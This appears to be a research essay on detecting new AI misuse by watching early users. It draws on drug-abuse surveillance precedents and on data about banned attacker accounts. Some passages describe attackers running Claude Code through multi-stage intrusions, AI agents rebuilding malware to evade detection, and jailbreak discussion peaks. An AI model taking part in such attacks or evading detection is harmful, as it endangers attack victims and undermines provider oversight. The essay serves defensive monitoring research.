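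The Twitter results are the closest match for misuse that people share openly, such as a prompt that gets round a safeguard. Anyone can see who posted it and who follows them. If well-connected accounts share the prompt no earlier than randomly chosen ones, even after allowing for how often they post, investigators should look for a public source. But like #beatcancer, such a prompt could spread too fast for comparing the two groups to give any warning.

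Garcia-Herranz and colleagues proposed watching friends partly because monitoring a whole network is costly and intrusive. That reason does not apply to a provider, which already holds everyone's records and can scan them cheaply for anything it knows how to recognise. Public health researchers have scanned records this way for flu. In *Towards a Social Media-based Disease Surveillance System*, Drakesmith, Antypas and colleagues (2025) produced alerts for Wales by searching Twitter for keywords. Nobody knows the keywords for a misuse that has not yet appeared, so the case for sentinels is strongest where a person has to read the records and can read only a few.

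A sentinel can also be a place, such as a clinic. *An integrated framework for modelling respiratory disease transmission and designing surveillance networks* combines data on clinic attendance and road traffic in the Brazilian state of Bahia to score how suitable each place is for a sentinel clinic. A provider could similarly compare the resellers and apps through which people reach its system and look most closely at those where earlier misuses appeared first, without needing to know who anyone's friends are.

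## Watching early misusers of new medicines and drugs

Most people use a new medicine properly, but a small group may misuse it from the start, and the same is true of a new AI system. Health authorities and researchers have been watching for early misusers of medicines since the 1990s. Their work is the closest tested precedent for doing the same with AI systems.

### Tramadol in the United States

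The painkiller tramadol went on sale in the United States in 1995 as Ultram. Although it is a weak opioid, an expert committee advised the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) not to make it a controlled drug, because Europeans had seldom abused it. Adams, Breiner and colleagues (2006), in *A Comparison of the Abuse Liability of Tramadol, NSAIDs, and Hydrocodone*, give another reason: doctors are less willing to prescribe controlled painkillers, and many patients' pain goes undertreated. As a condition, an independent steering committee had to watch for unexpectedly high abuse. The manufacturer, Ortho-McNeil, paid for this work.

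*A postmarketing surveillance program to monitor Ultram (tramadol hydrochloride) abuse* (Cicero, Adams and colleagues, 1999) describes the first three years of this program. The steering committee questioned a network of drug abuse specialists about the high-risk people they worked with, and added the reports that the FDA received unprompted. It then calculated the number of abuse cases per patient prescribed the drug.

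In 1996 the tramadol surveillance network included 150 people who ran methadone clinics or other treatment programmes, according to Oncology NEWS International's *Postmarketing Surveillance for Drug Abuse Supports Nonscheduled Status of Tramadol*. The committee also followed about 35 online discussion groups of recreational drug users, and tracked sales by postal code because it expected any abuse to be local. *An independent assessment of MEDWatch reporting for abuse/dependence and withdrawal from Ultram* (Woody, Senay and colleagues, 2003) found that questioning specialists uncovered more cases of abuse than unprompted reports alone.

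The reported rate peaked at about two cases per 100,000 patients during the first 18 months, which Cicero and colleagues describe as a period of experimentation. In the last 18 months it was below one per 100,000. People with a history of substance abuse accounted for 97% of the cases.

The cases clustered in a few places, none of which had many street drug users. Heroin users in the north-east tried tramadol, ranked it very low and would not buy it. Thirteen of the first 75 cases came from Atlanta, where the committee sent a team to investigate. Twelve of those 13 patients had a known history of opiate abuse, and doctors had given them tramadol as a "nonaddictive" alternative. The committee asked the company's sales staff to remind doctors that the risk of abuse was low but not zero.

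Reports from Atlanta then fell sharply, although Oncology NEWS International's account covers only the first few months. The watchers had found a cause they could address without cutting off anyone's access. An AI provider that investigates a cluster of misuse might similarly find that its own advertising or a careless reseller is attracting the misuse.

### Did abuse peak early?

The reported rate of abuse peaked early, but a rate can fall while the number of cases stays the same or grows. Suppose 20 people abuse a drug that a million patients take. If the number of patients doubles and the same 20 people keep abusing it, the rate halves. The same can happen to the rate of misuse on an AI system as ordinary users join. Informants may also report fewer cases once a drug is no longer new.

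Hospital records show a growing problem with tramadol. *Schedules of Controlled Substances* (2013), the US Drug Enforcement Administration's proposal to control the drug, reports that abuse-related emergency visits rose from 645 in 1995 to 2,329 in 2001, before falling to 1,714 in 2002. Tramadol was on sale for only part of 1995, which exaggerates the rise. Under a redesigned survey, whose figures are not comparable with the earlier ones, visits for non-medical use rose from 4,849 in 2004 to 16,251 in 2010.

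Doctors were also prescribing more tramadol, but that does not explain the whole increase. There were about 28 to 34 such visits per 100,000 prescriptions each year from 2004 to 2007, and 46 in 2008. By then the DEA described the people who had abused tramadol as "a wide spectrum of individuals of different ages".

The committee's informants reported little of this growth. Cicero, Inciardi and colleagues (2005) surveyed 309 drug abuse experts and 100 police agencies every quarter, and concluded that abuse remained very low even after cheaper generic versions appeared. Abuse was indeed low compared with that of stronger opioids such as oxycodone, which led to many more emergency visits per prescription. But the network probably saw only a small part of it. The network had recorded 75 cases by 1996, while hospitals recorded 645 visits in 1995 alone, though the two counts used different definitions.

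The programme also started without tracking diversion, the movement of legal medicines into illegal hands. *The diversion of Ultram, Ultracet, and generic tramadol HCL* reports that adding it was recommended at a 1998 FDA meeting, and that a nationwide survey was fully running by January 2002, nearly seven years after the launch.

DEA's *Schedules of Controlled Substances* (2014) made tramadol a controlled drug in the United States. About 1.4 million Americans misused it in 2022, according to a national survey cited in *Evaluating tramadol utilization and patterns by county-level social determinants of health characteristics*. The early figures therefore poorly predicted how many people would eventually misuse the drug.

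Early users of tramadol were also a poor guide to its misuse in other countries. *A Systematic Review of Laboratory Evidence for the Abuse Potential of Tramadol* reports that abuse is generally low where many other opioids are available, but often a problem where they are heavily restricted. Studies in Egypt and other African countries have found rates as high as 8.8% among adolescents and 12.3% among young adults. Misusers may likewise ignore a new AI system while a rival suits them better, then turn to it when the rival tightens its safeguards. Watching the system's early users would give no warning of that change.

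### Past abuse or early use?

In the tramadol figures, a history of substance abuse was a much better sign of who would abuse the drug than being an early patient. At its peak, the reported rate of abuse in the first 18 months was only about two or three times the later rate. By contrast, Cicero and colleagues report that 97% of abuse cases had a history of substance abuse. Dividing that by the share of all patients with such a history gives the enrichment, which would be 9.7 if that share was 10% and about 19 if it was 5%.

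The 97% is probably too high, because many of the informants treated addiction for a living and would seldom meet someone who had never abused a drug before tramadol. Such people do exist. *The Investigation of Tramadol Dependence with No History of Substance Abuse* surveys cases in Guangzhou and describes non-medical tramadol use in China as especially common among opiate addicts and adolescents.

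Adams and colleagues provide evidence that doesn't depend on those informants. They followed 11,352 Americans with chronic pain for a year, excluding anyone whose doctor thought they had a current substance abuse problem. Patients started on tramadol, hydrocodone (a stronger opioid) or an anti-inflammatory drug. Interviewers telephoned them up to nine times to ask, for example, whether they had raised their own dose or found it hard to stop.

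| Drug | Scored positive for abuse at least once | Scored positive more than once |
|---|---|---|
| Anti-inflammatory drugs | 2.5% | 0.5% |
| Tramadol | 2.7% | 0.7% |
| Hydrocodone | 4.9% | 1.2% |

Tramadol patients scored positive about as often as patients on anti-inflammatory drugs, which hardly anyone abuses. This supports the idea that early tramadol abuse was concentrated among people who already had a drug problem. It also suggests that most of the positive scores for tramadol were false alarms, which the researchers could recognise only because they had a comparison drug. A provider could similarly check a test for a new kind of misuse by running it on records from an older system that could not be misused in that way.

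### Following the first patients

Prescription-event monitoring, a method developed in England, follows the first several thousand patients given a new drug. Researchers use prescriptions to identify the patients, then ask each patient's doctor what has happened to the patient since, whether or not the doctor suspects the drug. They therefore know how many people they are following and can notice problems that nobody thought to report. The equivalent for an AI system would be to review all activity on the first several thousand accounts.

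The method suits fairly common side effects better than rare abuse. At two reported cases per 100,000 patients, a group of 10,000 would have about an 18% chance of including at least one. Closer follow-up would probably find cases that informants missed, but patients who abuse a drug have reason to hide it from the doctor who prescribes it.

Early patients can also differ from later ones because doctors choose who gets a new drug. They may try it first on people for whom older drugs haven't worked or would be unsafe. Adams and colleagues, for instance, gave tramadol without randomisation to some patients whose conditions, such as stomach bleeding, made anti-inflammatory drugs unsafe. In Atlanta, doctors picked out former opiate abusers for tramadol, so the first patients there were more likely to abuse it than later patients would be. If wary doctors had instead kept tramadol from anyone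 with such a history, it would have looked safer among the first patients than it really was.

Likewise, if a provider gives vetted companies access first, a low rate of misuse among them is weak evidence of what will happen when anyone can sign up.

Authorities can also search all patients' records for suspicious behaviour, not just those of early patients. *Early Detection of Prescription Drug Abuse Using Doctor Shopping Monitoring* describes how French researchers use insurance claims to look for patients who get overlapping prescriptions from several doctors. The French network combines this with surveys of people who abuse drugs, records of forged prescriptions and studies of drug-related deaths, since each source lacks some cases that another may include. An AI provider could also look for people who spread one suspicious task over several accounts.

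### Interviews with regular drug users in Australia

Each year, Australian researchers ask people who regularly use illegal drugs what is changing. The Illicit Drug Reporting System (IDRS) began in Sydney in 1996 and has covered every capital city since 2000. Sutherland, Uporova and colleagues (2025), in *Illicit Drug Reporting System (IDRS) Interviews 2025*, explain that new trends are likely to emerge in the capitals, which have the largest drug markets, and may then spread elsewhere.

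In 2025 the researchers interviewed 865 people. Participants must be adults who have injected drugs on at least six days in the past six months and have lived in the city for most of the past year. The researchers recruited more than half through services that provide clean needles, and 37% by word of mouth. Each participant receives A$40 for an interview of up to an hour.

A sister project, the Ecstasy and Related Drugs Reporting System, interviews people who regularly use ecstasy or other illegal stimulants. It finds most of them through Facebook advertisements and word of mouth, according to *Nitrous Oxide Sourcing, Use and Harms*.

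Both projects choose people whose habits make them likely to come across any new drug, whereas Rogers's categories would suggest looking for people who were early to try a particular one. The people they choose also risk little by talking, because the interviews are confidential and the needle services exist to help. A provider that bans every misuser it finds gives misusers no comparable reason to talk, but it could pay independent researchers to interview them anonymously.

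The best-known success of the IDRS concerns strong forms of methamphetamine, including the crystals known as ice. *Emergence of Potent Forms of Methamphetamine in Sydney Australia* (Topp, Degenhardt and colleagues, 2002) reports that two key informants, people in regular contact with drug users, first mentioned the use of these forms in 1998. By 2001, substantial proportions of the drug users interviewed had recently taken them. The Strategist, a policy website, dates the peak of the resulting national crisis to around 2014 or 2015, more than 15 years after the first mentions.

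Topp and colleagues chose this example to show the system working, and it is hard to know how many other drugs two informants mentioned one year that nobody went on to use. They also compared early mentions with later use among the same kinds of people, so they did not measure whether the mentions came before use in the general population.

The interviews can easily miss some trends. The median age of participants rose from 34 in 2005 to 47 in 2025, when three-quarters were 41 or older. This may reflect a real rise in the age of people who inject drugs, but the interviews would still be slow to pick up a new habit among 20-year-olds who don't inject. Participants also report what they believed they were taking, so the interviews could miss cases where a dealer secretly substituted another drug.

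In 2023 the researchers aimed to interview 100 people in Darwin but found only 46, and could not publish separate results for the city. They suspect that a disruption to the local drug market had kept people away from the needle services. They therefore collected much less data on Darwin when its drug market was probably changing. An AI provider could have the same problem if a sudden change in how people misuse its system also leads the users it is watching to go elsewhere.

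The researchers do not claim that their participants represent all drug users. In *Hidden Populations, Online Purposive Sampling, and External Validity*, Barratt, Ferris and Lenton (2014) tested a similar kind of sample by comparing 753 ecstasy users recruited online with 726 found by a national household survey. The two groups differed significantly in their backgrounds and the drugs they used. Samples like these are therefore a poor basis for estimating how many Australians use a drug.

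A sentinel group has to be similar from year to year, because otherwise a change in who took part could look like a change in drug use. It doesn't have to be typical. Sutherland and colleagues therefore recruit at the same places each year where possible. About a quarter of the 2025 participants had also taken part in 2024, but in earlier analyses, leaving out repeat participants made little difference to the national results.

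Even a consistent group can't show by itself whether others will follow. Connections' *New Drug Trends report highlights significant changes in substance use in Australia* (2024) reports that in 2024 the ecstasy project found the highest use of non-prescribed stimulants, such as ADHD medicines, since its monitoring began. Researchers would have to compare this finding with later surveys of the whole population to learn whether it predicts wider use.

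Yearly interviews are also too slow for much AI misuse. The 2025 round ended in mid-July, so the interviews could not detect a trend that began in August until the next round, about ten months later. Methamphetamine took years to spread, but a form of AI misuse that doubled every two weeks would become about a million times as common in ten months if nothing stopped it.

The Strategist considers testing wastewater for drug residues a much more effective early warning system than older sources such as user surveys. *Co-design of the Australian Prompt Response Network*, however, says that wastewater analysis and other routine monitoring can identify trends over time but do not help to detect early signals. Both can be right, because wastewater covers almost everyone in a city and so is good for measuring a drug that laboratories already test for, whereas a person can mention a drug that nobody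 had thought to look for.

### Drug forums after the OxyContin change

Online forums can show misuse sooner than yearly interviews, because people post whenever they like. On 9 August 2010 Purdue Pharma replaced its opioid painkiller OxyContin with a version that was harder to tamper with. In *Monitoring of Internet Forums to Evaluate Reactions*, McNaughton, Coplan and colleagues (2014) studied how recreational drug users on seven public forums responded to the change. Some of the researchers worked for Purdue, which had an interest in showing that the new version deterred abuse.

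Over about three years, the researchers found 37 methods of getting round the new design. Users posted 24 of them in the first seven and a half weeks and only three in the following quarter. A provider that releases a new safeguard should therefore expect many of the attempts to defeat it to appear almost at once, and have people ready to look for them.

Most of these methods attracted little interest, and users mentioned 25 of the 37 fewer than ten times each. Users described 32 as workable at least once, but only 498 of the 5,677 posts about the new version reported a method that worked, and such posts became rarer over time. Counting new methods in the first weeks would have greatly exaggerated the later problem. Since none of the methods became popular on these forums, the study can't show how much warning the forums would have given of one that did.

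Opinion also turned against OxyContin. Before the change, posts that endorsed abusing it were 1.9 times as common as posts that discouraged it, but afterwards discouraging posts were 1.2 times as common as endorsing ones. Over the same period, the balance of posts became more favourable to two other opioids, Vicodin and Dilaudid, mainly because fewer people discouraged abusing them. These figures don't show whether OxyContin users stopped abusing opioids or moved to another one.

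The study also shows how hard it is to search forums for something new, and this is equally true of forums where criminals discuss AI. Drug users called the new tablets "OP", after the letters stamped on them, but on forums "OP" also means the original poster. Largely because of this, 69% of the posts the search picked out as being about the new tablets were irrelevant or too ambiguous to use, and people had to read the posts to rule them out.

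Nobody can verify that a person who posts a method has tried it. McNaughton and colleagues argue that members of these forums tend to correct claims that don't match their own experience, which makes the posts more reliable than they might seem. An AI provider can check such claims more directly by testing a posted method on its own system and searching its records for anyone who has used it.

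## Who the early users of AI systems are

Most of a chatbot's first users decide for themselves to try it, whereas doctors chose tramadol's first patients. These early users are therefore seldom typical of later users. In the months after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, about 80% of its weekly users had typically masculine first names, according to DESIblitz, a news site reporting on a study by OpenAI. By June 2025, typically feminine names were more common.

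OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption has expanded* (2026) shows that more than half of active users now write mainly in languages other than English. Among languages with at least a million active users, Uzbek, Kazakh and Burmese have grown fastest as a share of users since July 2023. The users are also getting older. OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), which relies on self-reported ages, shows that the share of messages from people aged 35 and over grew by more than ten percentage points in a year in France and Czechia.

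### A survey of early ChatGPT users

*Who uses general-purpose AI?* (Gerling, Teubner and Braesemann, 2026) reports a survey of regular ChatGPT users conducted in April 2023, within five months of ChatGPT's release. The researchers, based in Berlin and Oxford, recruited participants through Prolific, a website that pays people to answer surveys. They started with 1,000 people who said they could program, because they expected programmers to be more likely to have tried ChatGPT. A week later they invited back the 565 who used it at least once a month. Of these, 387 responded, and the researchers kept 344 after removing people who left the survey unfinished, took too long or failed attention checks. Two-thirds were 25 or younger, and nearly nine in ten lived in Europe.

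Participants rated statements about ChatGPT on a scale from 1 to 7. The statements that people tended to rate alike fell into six themes: satisfaction with the answers, trust, convenience, usefulness at work, a sense of human contact, and worries about privacy. The researchers then grouped participants with similar ratings.

| Type | Share of participants | Used ChatGPT more than once a week | Average privacy concern (1 to 7) |
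|---|---|---|---|
| AI Enthusiasts | 25.6% | 71.6% | 4.5 |
| Naïve Pragmatists | 20.6% | 59.2% | 2.2 |
| Cautious Adopters | 35.5% | 42.6% | 4.8 |
| Reserved Explorers | 18.3% | 33.3% | 4.3 |

Enthusiasts knew the most about AI and were most likely to feel they were dealing with something human. Pragmatists mainly wanted results. Cautious Adopters weighed the benefits against the risks, while Reserved Explorers saw little use for ChatGPT and would not have missed it.

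One statistical test favoured nine groups over four. The researchers chose four partly because companies would find it impractical to plan for many more, so the types are a convenient summary rather than sharply separate kinds of people.

In a press release, *Beyond the hype* (2026), the researchers say the results challenge the idea that early adopters are all tech-savvy enthusiasts. The survey supports this, since only a quarter of participants were Enthusiasts even though everyone could program. But the four types did not differ significantly in age, sex or employment, so a provider could not use those details to tell them apart.

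The survey provides almost no evidence about misuse. The researchers asked whether participants feared that others would misuse what they typed, but not whether participants had misused ChatGPT themselves. They also left out anyone who used it less than once a month, which would exclude a person who opened an account for a single fraud. A group of 344 would probably contain no cases of a rare misuse anyway. The researchers surveyed no later users, so they could not compare them with early users.

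Three of the four types of user worried about what might happen to their data but kept using ChatGPT anyway, which is slightly encouraging for a provider. If misusers behave similarly, knowing that a company keeps records will not drive all of them away, though it may make them more careful about what they type.

### How use changed as Claude spread

Usage logs cover far more people than a survey and record what they actually did. Anthropic (2026) sampled a million conversations from 5 to 12 February 2026 for the March edition of its Economic Index. They came from Claude.ai, its chat service, and its API, which lets developers build Claude into their own software. Anthropic matched each conversation to a work task on a standard American list.

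The ten most common tasks made up 24% of use on Claude.ai in November 2025 and 19% in February 2026. Over the same period, personal conversations rose from 35% to 42% of the total, and coursework fell from 19% to 12%. The average American wage for the tasks people brought fell from $49.30 to $47.90 an hour.

Anthropic considers this consistent with an adoption curve in which early adopters favour a few valuable uses, such as coding, and later adopters bring a much wider range. But newcomers can't account for the whole change. Programmers were also moving their work from Claude.ai to the API, and students in some countries were on holiday. Coursework fell by 12 percentage points in countries where most students were on a break, but only 5 where they were in term. The week also overlapped with Anthropic's Super Bowl advertisements, which brought in many first-time users, so a different week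 might have shown a smaller shift.

Almost all the tasks in the February sample had appeared in earlier samples, so newcomers seem to have changed how common each task was more than they added new ones. This might favour watching early users, because uses that become common later should already occur among them in small numbers.

But a list of work tasks is a poor tool for finding new misuse. A fraudster's request for a phishing email may fall under the same task as a shopkeeper's request for an email to customers, so a new misuse could appear and grow without adding a task to the list.

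### Why older accounts differ from newer ones

Anthropic also found that people who had signed up at least six months earlier were 7 percentage points more likely than everyone else to be using Claude for work. People who had joined a year earlier devoted 38% of their conversations to personal matters, against 44% for the newest users. The requests that came from the oldest accounts on average included AI research, managing versions of code and raising money for start-ups, while those from the newest included haikus, sports scores and food for parties.

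The older accounts had slightly more varied uses. Their ten most common tasks made up 20.7% of their conversations, compared with 22.2% for newer accounts. Both figures are above the 19% for all users, probably because the two groups favour somewhat different tasks. If so, newcomers can make overall use more varied even though their own use is less varied.

Longer-standing users' conversations also succeeded about 5 percentage points more often, as judged by Claude itself. The gap was about 3 points when Anthropic compared people doing the same narrow task, and about 4 when it also controlled for the model, the country and the type of use.

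There are three main explanations for these gaps, and each has different implications for catching misuse.

Someone who has used Claude for a year may have learned what it does well and how to ask for it. If so, a fraudster who joins today will become more capable with time, and the most sophisticated misuse should come from experienced users, whenever they joined. A provider would then have to keep watching accounts as they age.

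The people who joined first may instead have differed from later users from the start, as programmers differ from people who want sports scores. Later users would then never resemble them, however long they stayed, and a provider would learn little about later users by studying early ones.

Finally, older accounts belong to people who stayed. Those who got little out of Claude may have left, which would make the remaining users look more successful than the whole group that joined when they did. The provider has also had longer to find and ban misusers among older accounts, so these accounts will show less misuse than new ones even if the people who opened them were no more honest.

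Anthropic's comparison can't separate these explanations because it covers different people at one point in time. Researchers need to follow the same people over time. Hicke and Tomlinson (2026) did this in *Adopt ≠ Adapt*, with about 12,000 users of Microsoft's Bing Copilot between April and September 2024. They could not see when each person had first used Copilot, so they treated anyone who hadn't used it in the previous three months as new.

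Over those six months, simple factual questions fell from 62.4% to 49.2% of what people asked Copilot to do, while requests to write text rose from 6.1% to 11.6%. Each person's messages became 6% to 10% more complex, but changes across the whole population were about three times as large. Most of the shift came from new users whose habits differed from those of earlier users.

This supports the second explanation, at least for Copilot in 2024. But Copilot's newcomers did more complex work than its earlier users, whereas Claude's newcomers made simpler requests. Late users therefore differ between systems, and a provider has to find out what its own are like.

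OpenAI's figures seem to support learning, though one of them can never fall. OpenAI followed a sample of people who opened accounts between October 2025 and May 2026. Six months after signing up, they were sending 50% more messages a day and had tried twice as many kinds of task. The second figure counts every kind a person has ever tried, so someone who tries five kinds in the first month and one new kind in each of the next five months doubles the total while exploring less. Copilot users did explore less over time. When each user's time on the service is divided into quarters, the number of different purposes and subjects they brought fell by about 10% to 30% between the first quarter and the last.

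OpenAI's *How people are using ChatGPT* attributes rising activity to better models and to people discovering new uses. A better model can change what new and long-time users do at the same time, so a long-time user may take up a scam on the day a new model makes it practical.

OpenAI also left banned users out of its six-month comparison. That makes sense in a study of ordinary use, but it excludes many of the people a provider would most want to follow. Accounts that companies have banned are a separate body of evidence.

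Anthropic's *Economic Index June 2026 report* (2026) again described early adopters as highly technical and said that the most recent users bring tasks from lower-paid work, but it gave no new figures for the gap between older and newer accounts. Anthropic had also begun to sample conversations continuously, instead of for one week per edition, which would help to catch fast-moving misuse.

Researchers outside the companies seldom have such data. Many use WildChat, a public collection of conversations with people who received free access to OpenAI's models in return for sharing what they wrote. Hicke and Tomlinson found that WildChat's users most resembled Copilot's heaviest users. Even among the least active people in each group, programming made up 14.5% of WildChat conversations but 5.1% of Copilot's. Researchers who use WildChat to study the first signs of misuse are therefore watching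 unusually skilled people who agreed to share their conversations.

### Misuse that appears late

If later users differ from early ones, some misuse should appear among the later users first. For example, a scam might take no technical skill but require fluent Burmese and knowledge of how people in Myanmar send money. A system's first users may include almost nobody who could run it. If 0.05% of all accounts are running the scam but only 0.01% of accounts from the first month are, the enrichment is 0.2. If the scam doubles every two weeks, the formula then gives a lead time of minus 4.6 weeks. The watched group is more than a month behind everyone else, so the provider would have done better to watch a random sample.

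Some misuse may not appear until long after a model's release, when an occasion for it arises. In its June report, Anthropic found that conversations about tax were eight times as common on 14 April, the day before the American filing deadline, as on an average day in May. A provider that releases a model in May might therefore see little tax fraud until the following spring, even if the first users include people who would commit it.

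Early users are probably more useful for spotting jailbreaking, or attempts to get round a system's safeguards. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026), a study of posts on a Reddit forum, found that topics related to jailbreaking and content policy often peaked in early 2023 or around the release of GPT-5 in 2025. This resembles the rush of methods posted on drug forums after Purdue changed OxyContin. But the topics also include complaints about OpenAI's rules, so the peaks don't measure how many people tried to break them.

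The later peak came more than two years after ChatGPT's launch, when many of the people posting had probably been using it for a long time. A provider that looked only at accounts opened since GPT-5's release might have missed them. The first people to try a new model include experienced users of the old one, and a provider can list all these early users by the date they first used the new model.

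None of these studies measured whether early and late users misuse AI differently. The differences in skill, language and occupation make this likely but don't show how much misuse starts late. A provider could find out by reviewing its past cases and recording when each kind of misuse first appeared and how long the people responsible had been using the system.

Meanwhile, the provider could spread its reviews over successive groups of new users. If it had enough staff to review 12,000 accounts a year, it might review 1,000 from each month's sign-ups instead of 12,000 from the launch month. It would catch fewer of the tricks that technical users try first, but it would have a chance of noticing the Burmese scam. It could improve that chance by reviewing more accounts from languages and countries where use is growing quickly.

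A new user's habits may show early. Hicke and Tomlinson found that people who became heavy Copilot users behaved differently from others even early on. But a fraudster can begin with innocent questions, or buy an account that someone else opened months ago, in which case the early conversations would mislead the provider.

### When the provider chooses the early users

A provider can also decide who gets a system first. OpenAI did something similar in 2019 with GPT-2, a program that writes text. It feared people would use GPT-2 to produce fake news and spam, so in February it published only the smallest version. It released larger versions in May and August and the full one in November. This gave researchers time to study the risks, but anyone could download the published versions and run them without OpenAI seeing how they were used. The company had to look for misuse in other places, including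 public forums, where it found people discussing misuse but no direct evidence that they had carried it out.

OpenAI had a much better view of GPT-3's early users. From June 2020, people used the model through the company's own computers, and until November 2021 they had to join a waitlist. OpenAI also reviewed customers' plans before they could launch products built on the model.

In March 2022 OpenAI reported that its early precautions had focused on dangers it expected, such as misleading political content. It had since stopped hundreds of people and groups trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes. OpenAI had not foreseen some of these, and others were more common than it expected. Its examples included spam for dubious medical products and role-play of racist fantasies.

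This is good evidence that watching real users can reveal misuse that forecasts miss, even on a system with restricted access. It is weaker evidence about the first users, because the waitlist had ended four months earlier and some of the misusers may have joined after that. The misuse OpenAI found may also have differed from what it feared partly because some kinds are easier to catch. Spam is easier to spot because a spammer sends many similar messages, while a careful propagandist might look like any other writer.

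In 2026 companies restricted some systems much more tightly. In April, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model that is very good at finding security flaws. The aim was to let them repair important software before attackers had similar tools. OpenAI's Trusted Access for Cyber programme gives vetted people and companies fuller access to its models for security work.

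Such vetting makes the first users safer, but also less informative about misuse. Suppose one applicant in 10,000 intends a particular misuse, and vetting turns away 90% of these people and 10% of everyone else. The chance that at least one of 10,000 approved users intends that misuse is about 11%, compared with about 63% for 10,000 unvetted applicants. A provider that sees no misuse among its approved users has therefore learned mostly that its vetting works.

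The misuse that does occur among vetted users may also be unusual. It is more likely to involve a dishonest employee, stolen login details or someone skilled enough to deceive the provider. The provider needs to know about these threats, but may learn little from them about what thousands of ordinary fraudsters will do after a general release.

Vetted users can still help by showing the provider what a new model makes possible. When a security company uses it to find a serious flaw, the provider learns what an attacker could do with the model. The provider also knows who these users are and can ask what they were trying to achieve, which should make it easier to tell defensive work from an attack later. But their activity doesn't show which uses criminals will take up, or how quickly.

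Some restricted releases avoid this drawback because the company uses invitations only to limit numbers, as with some video apps, and does not check anyone's intentions. The first users may still be unrepresentative, especially if they pass invitations to their friends, but the company has not deliberately excluded the people most likely to misuse the system.

A provider that vets its first users could treat each later expansion of access as a new launch and monitor the people it has just admitted. It could also admit a small random group of unvetted applicants before everyone else, strictly limit how much they can do, and have people review their activity. If 10,000 were admitted this way, the provider would have the 63% chance in the example above, and any misuser it found would be one of only a few, rather than one of thousands.

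That would be reasonable if the main risk were minor scams, but reckless if the model could help someone cause a disaster. The provider of such a model may have to accept learning little about misuse from its first users, and rely more on testing what the model can do.

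## What AI companies' misuse records show about spread

A provider can also learn how misuse develops by studying the accounts it has banned. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) examines 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026.

### 832 banned accounts

Anthropic's automated safeguards and its investigators had found the accounts. Guru and colleagues, who work for the company, left out banned accounts if they knew too little about what the owner had done. They summarised the activity on each remaining account and matched it to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' techniques. The median account used Claude for 16 techniques. Most people wanted help preparing an attack, and 560 accounts used Claude to write malicious software, but only 54 used it to move between computers inside a victim's network.

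The researchers then gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, which shows how much a case should worry defenders, not how likely an attack is to succeed. They added up how threatening the person appeared, how much Claude contributed to the harm, and how much damage the activity did or could do. Because they added these parts instead of multiplying them, someone who builds working malware can still score high when investigators know of no victim.

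The share of accounts that scored medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first six months of the study to 56% in the second. Guru and colleagues report that less skilled attackers were increasingly using Claude inside networks they had already broken into, something that mostly a small high-risk group had done before. They also say better detection may have contributed to the rise.

Detection of riskier accounts would have to have improved a lot to explain the whole rise in their share. There was about one riskier account for every two low-risk ones in the first half, and about 1.3 for every one in the second. If the true mix of attackers stayed the same, Anthropic's chance of catching a riskier account, relative to a low-risk one, must have grown to about two and a half times what it was. That is possible, since the company was building new tools to catch such people. Claude also became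 more capable during the year, which could raise an attacker's score even if their aims and skills stayed the same. The rise is therefore reasonable evidence that dangerous misuse became more common among attackers, but a poor measure of how fast it did.

### Choosing whom to watch by their traits

The study measured how dangerous attackers were, not how early they adopted a new method, but it is still relevant to whether a provider could choose sentinels by traits such as skill.

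An attacker's technical skill and the number of techniques they used were only weakly correlated with the rest of the risk score, at 0.28 and 0.27 on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Either trait alone would account for only 7% or 8% of the variation in risk.

If skill and risk both followed bell curves, the most skilled tenth of these attackers would include about 21% of the most dangerous tenth, roughly twice the share expected by chance. A provider that watched only that most skilled tenth would miss almost four-fifths of the most dangerous attackers.

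The way people reached Claude did not predict risk either, as attackers who used only the chat service, only the API or only coding tools had similar risk scores. About 80% of the accounts had misused Claude Code, a coding agent that can run commands as well as write programs.

Attackers' skill matters little, partly because Claude can supply what they lack. The least skilled attackers used about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20, according to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year's worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026).

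The most dangerous attacker in the study, with the maximum score of 100, was the suspected state-sponsored group behind the campaign that Anthropic documented in November 2025. It would have been easy to overlook by technique count, because it used 30 techniques, while dozens of medium-risk accounts used about as many and several low-risk accounts used more. The group stood out because it had connected Claude Code to ordinary security-testing tools and let it carry out one stage of an attack after another, with people stepping in only at a few points.

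All these comparisons are between attackers. Skill might distinguish attackers from honest users better than it distinguishes dangerous attackers from minor ones, but a study of banned accounts can't test this because it includes no honest users.

People's requests to Claude were more informative than who they were. Guru and colleagues found that certain techniques, mostly for use inside a network the attacker had already entered, were three to five times as common among the highest-risk attackers as among all 832. So an attacker who used one of these techniques was three to five times as likely as the average attacker to be in the highest-risk group. Part of this link may exist because the risk score itself depends on what people asked for. Such requests also tend to come when an attack is already under way, so they can help a provider decide which case to investigate first but not whom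 to watch beforehand.

### How one method spread

The November 2025 campaign is the best-documented case of a new AI misuse that a provider saw early and then saw other attackers adopt. By September 2026, Anthropic had found the method in use by others, including a Russian espionage group whose AI agents rebuilt its malware whenever security software detected it, criminals linked to the extortion group ShinyHunters, and a lone French-speaking activist. The activist attacked European political parties in the spring of 2026, so the method had reached a single individual within about half a year.

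Anthropic reports that the method has reached every class of attacker it investigated, but three cases would be enough to support that claim, one each from a state service, a criminal group and a lone individual. Anthropic did not publish the share of attackers who used the method in November or in September, so outsiders cannot calculate a doubling time or a lead time. It also selects notable cases, which favours attacks that AI carries out mostly by itself over those in which it only writes an email.

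There are at least three ways the method could have spread, and each would call for watching different people.

Later attackers may have imitated the first group, whose campaign Anthropic described publicly in November. If they learned from that description, the company's warning to defenders also taught attackers, much as news reports taught hijackers. The order of events is weak evidence for this, because the September report covers only operations that Anthropic disrupted from December onwards, and some of them may have begun earlier. Anthropic also says the cyber cases were unconnected, which counts against the groups having taught one another, though each could have read the same article.

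In other fields, people do teach each other to misuse Claude. One person running an influence operation (a covert attempt to sway public opinion) was building a course on his methods. A Chinese state security bureau wrote a manual on using AI to monitor dissidents. A provider that caught one member of such an organisation would have good reason to look for that person's colleagues.

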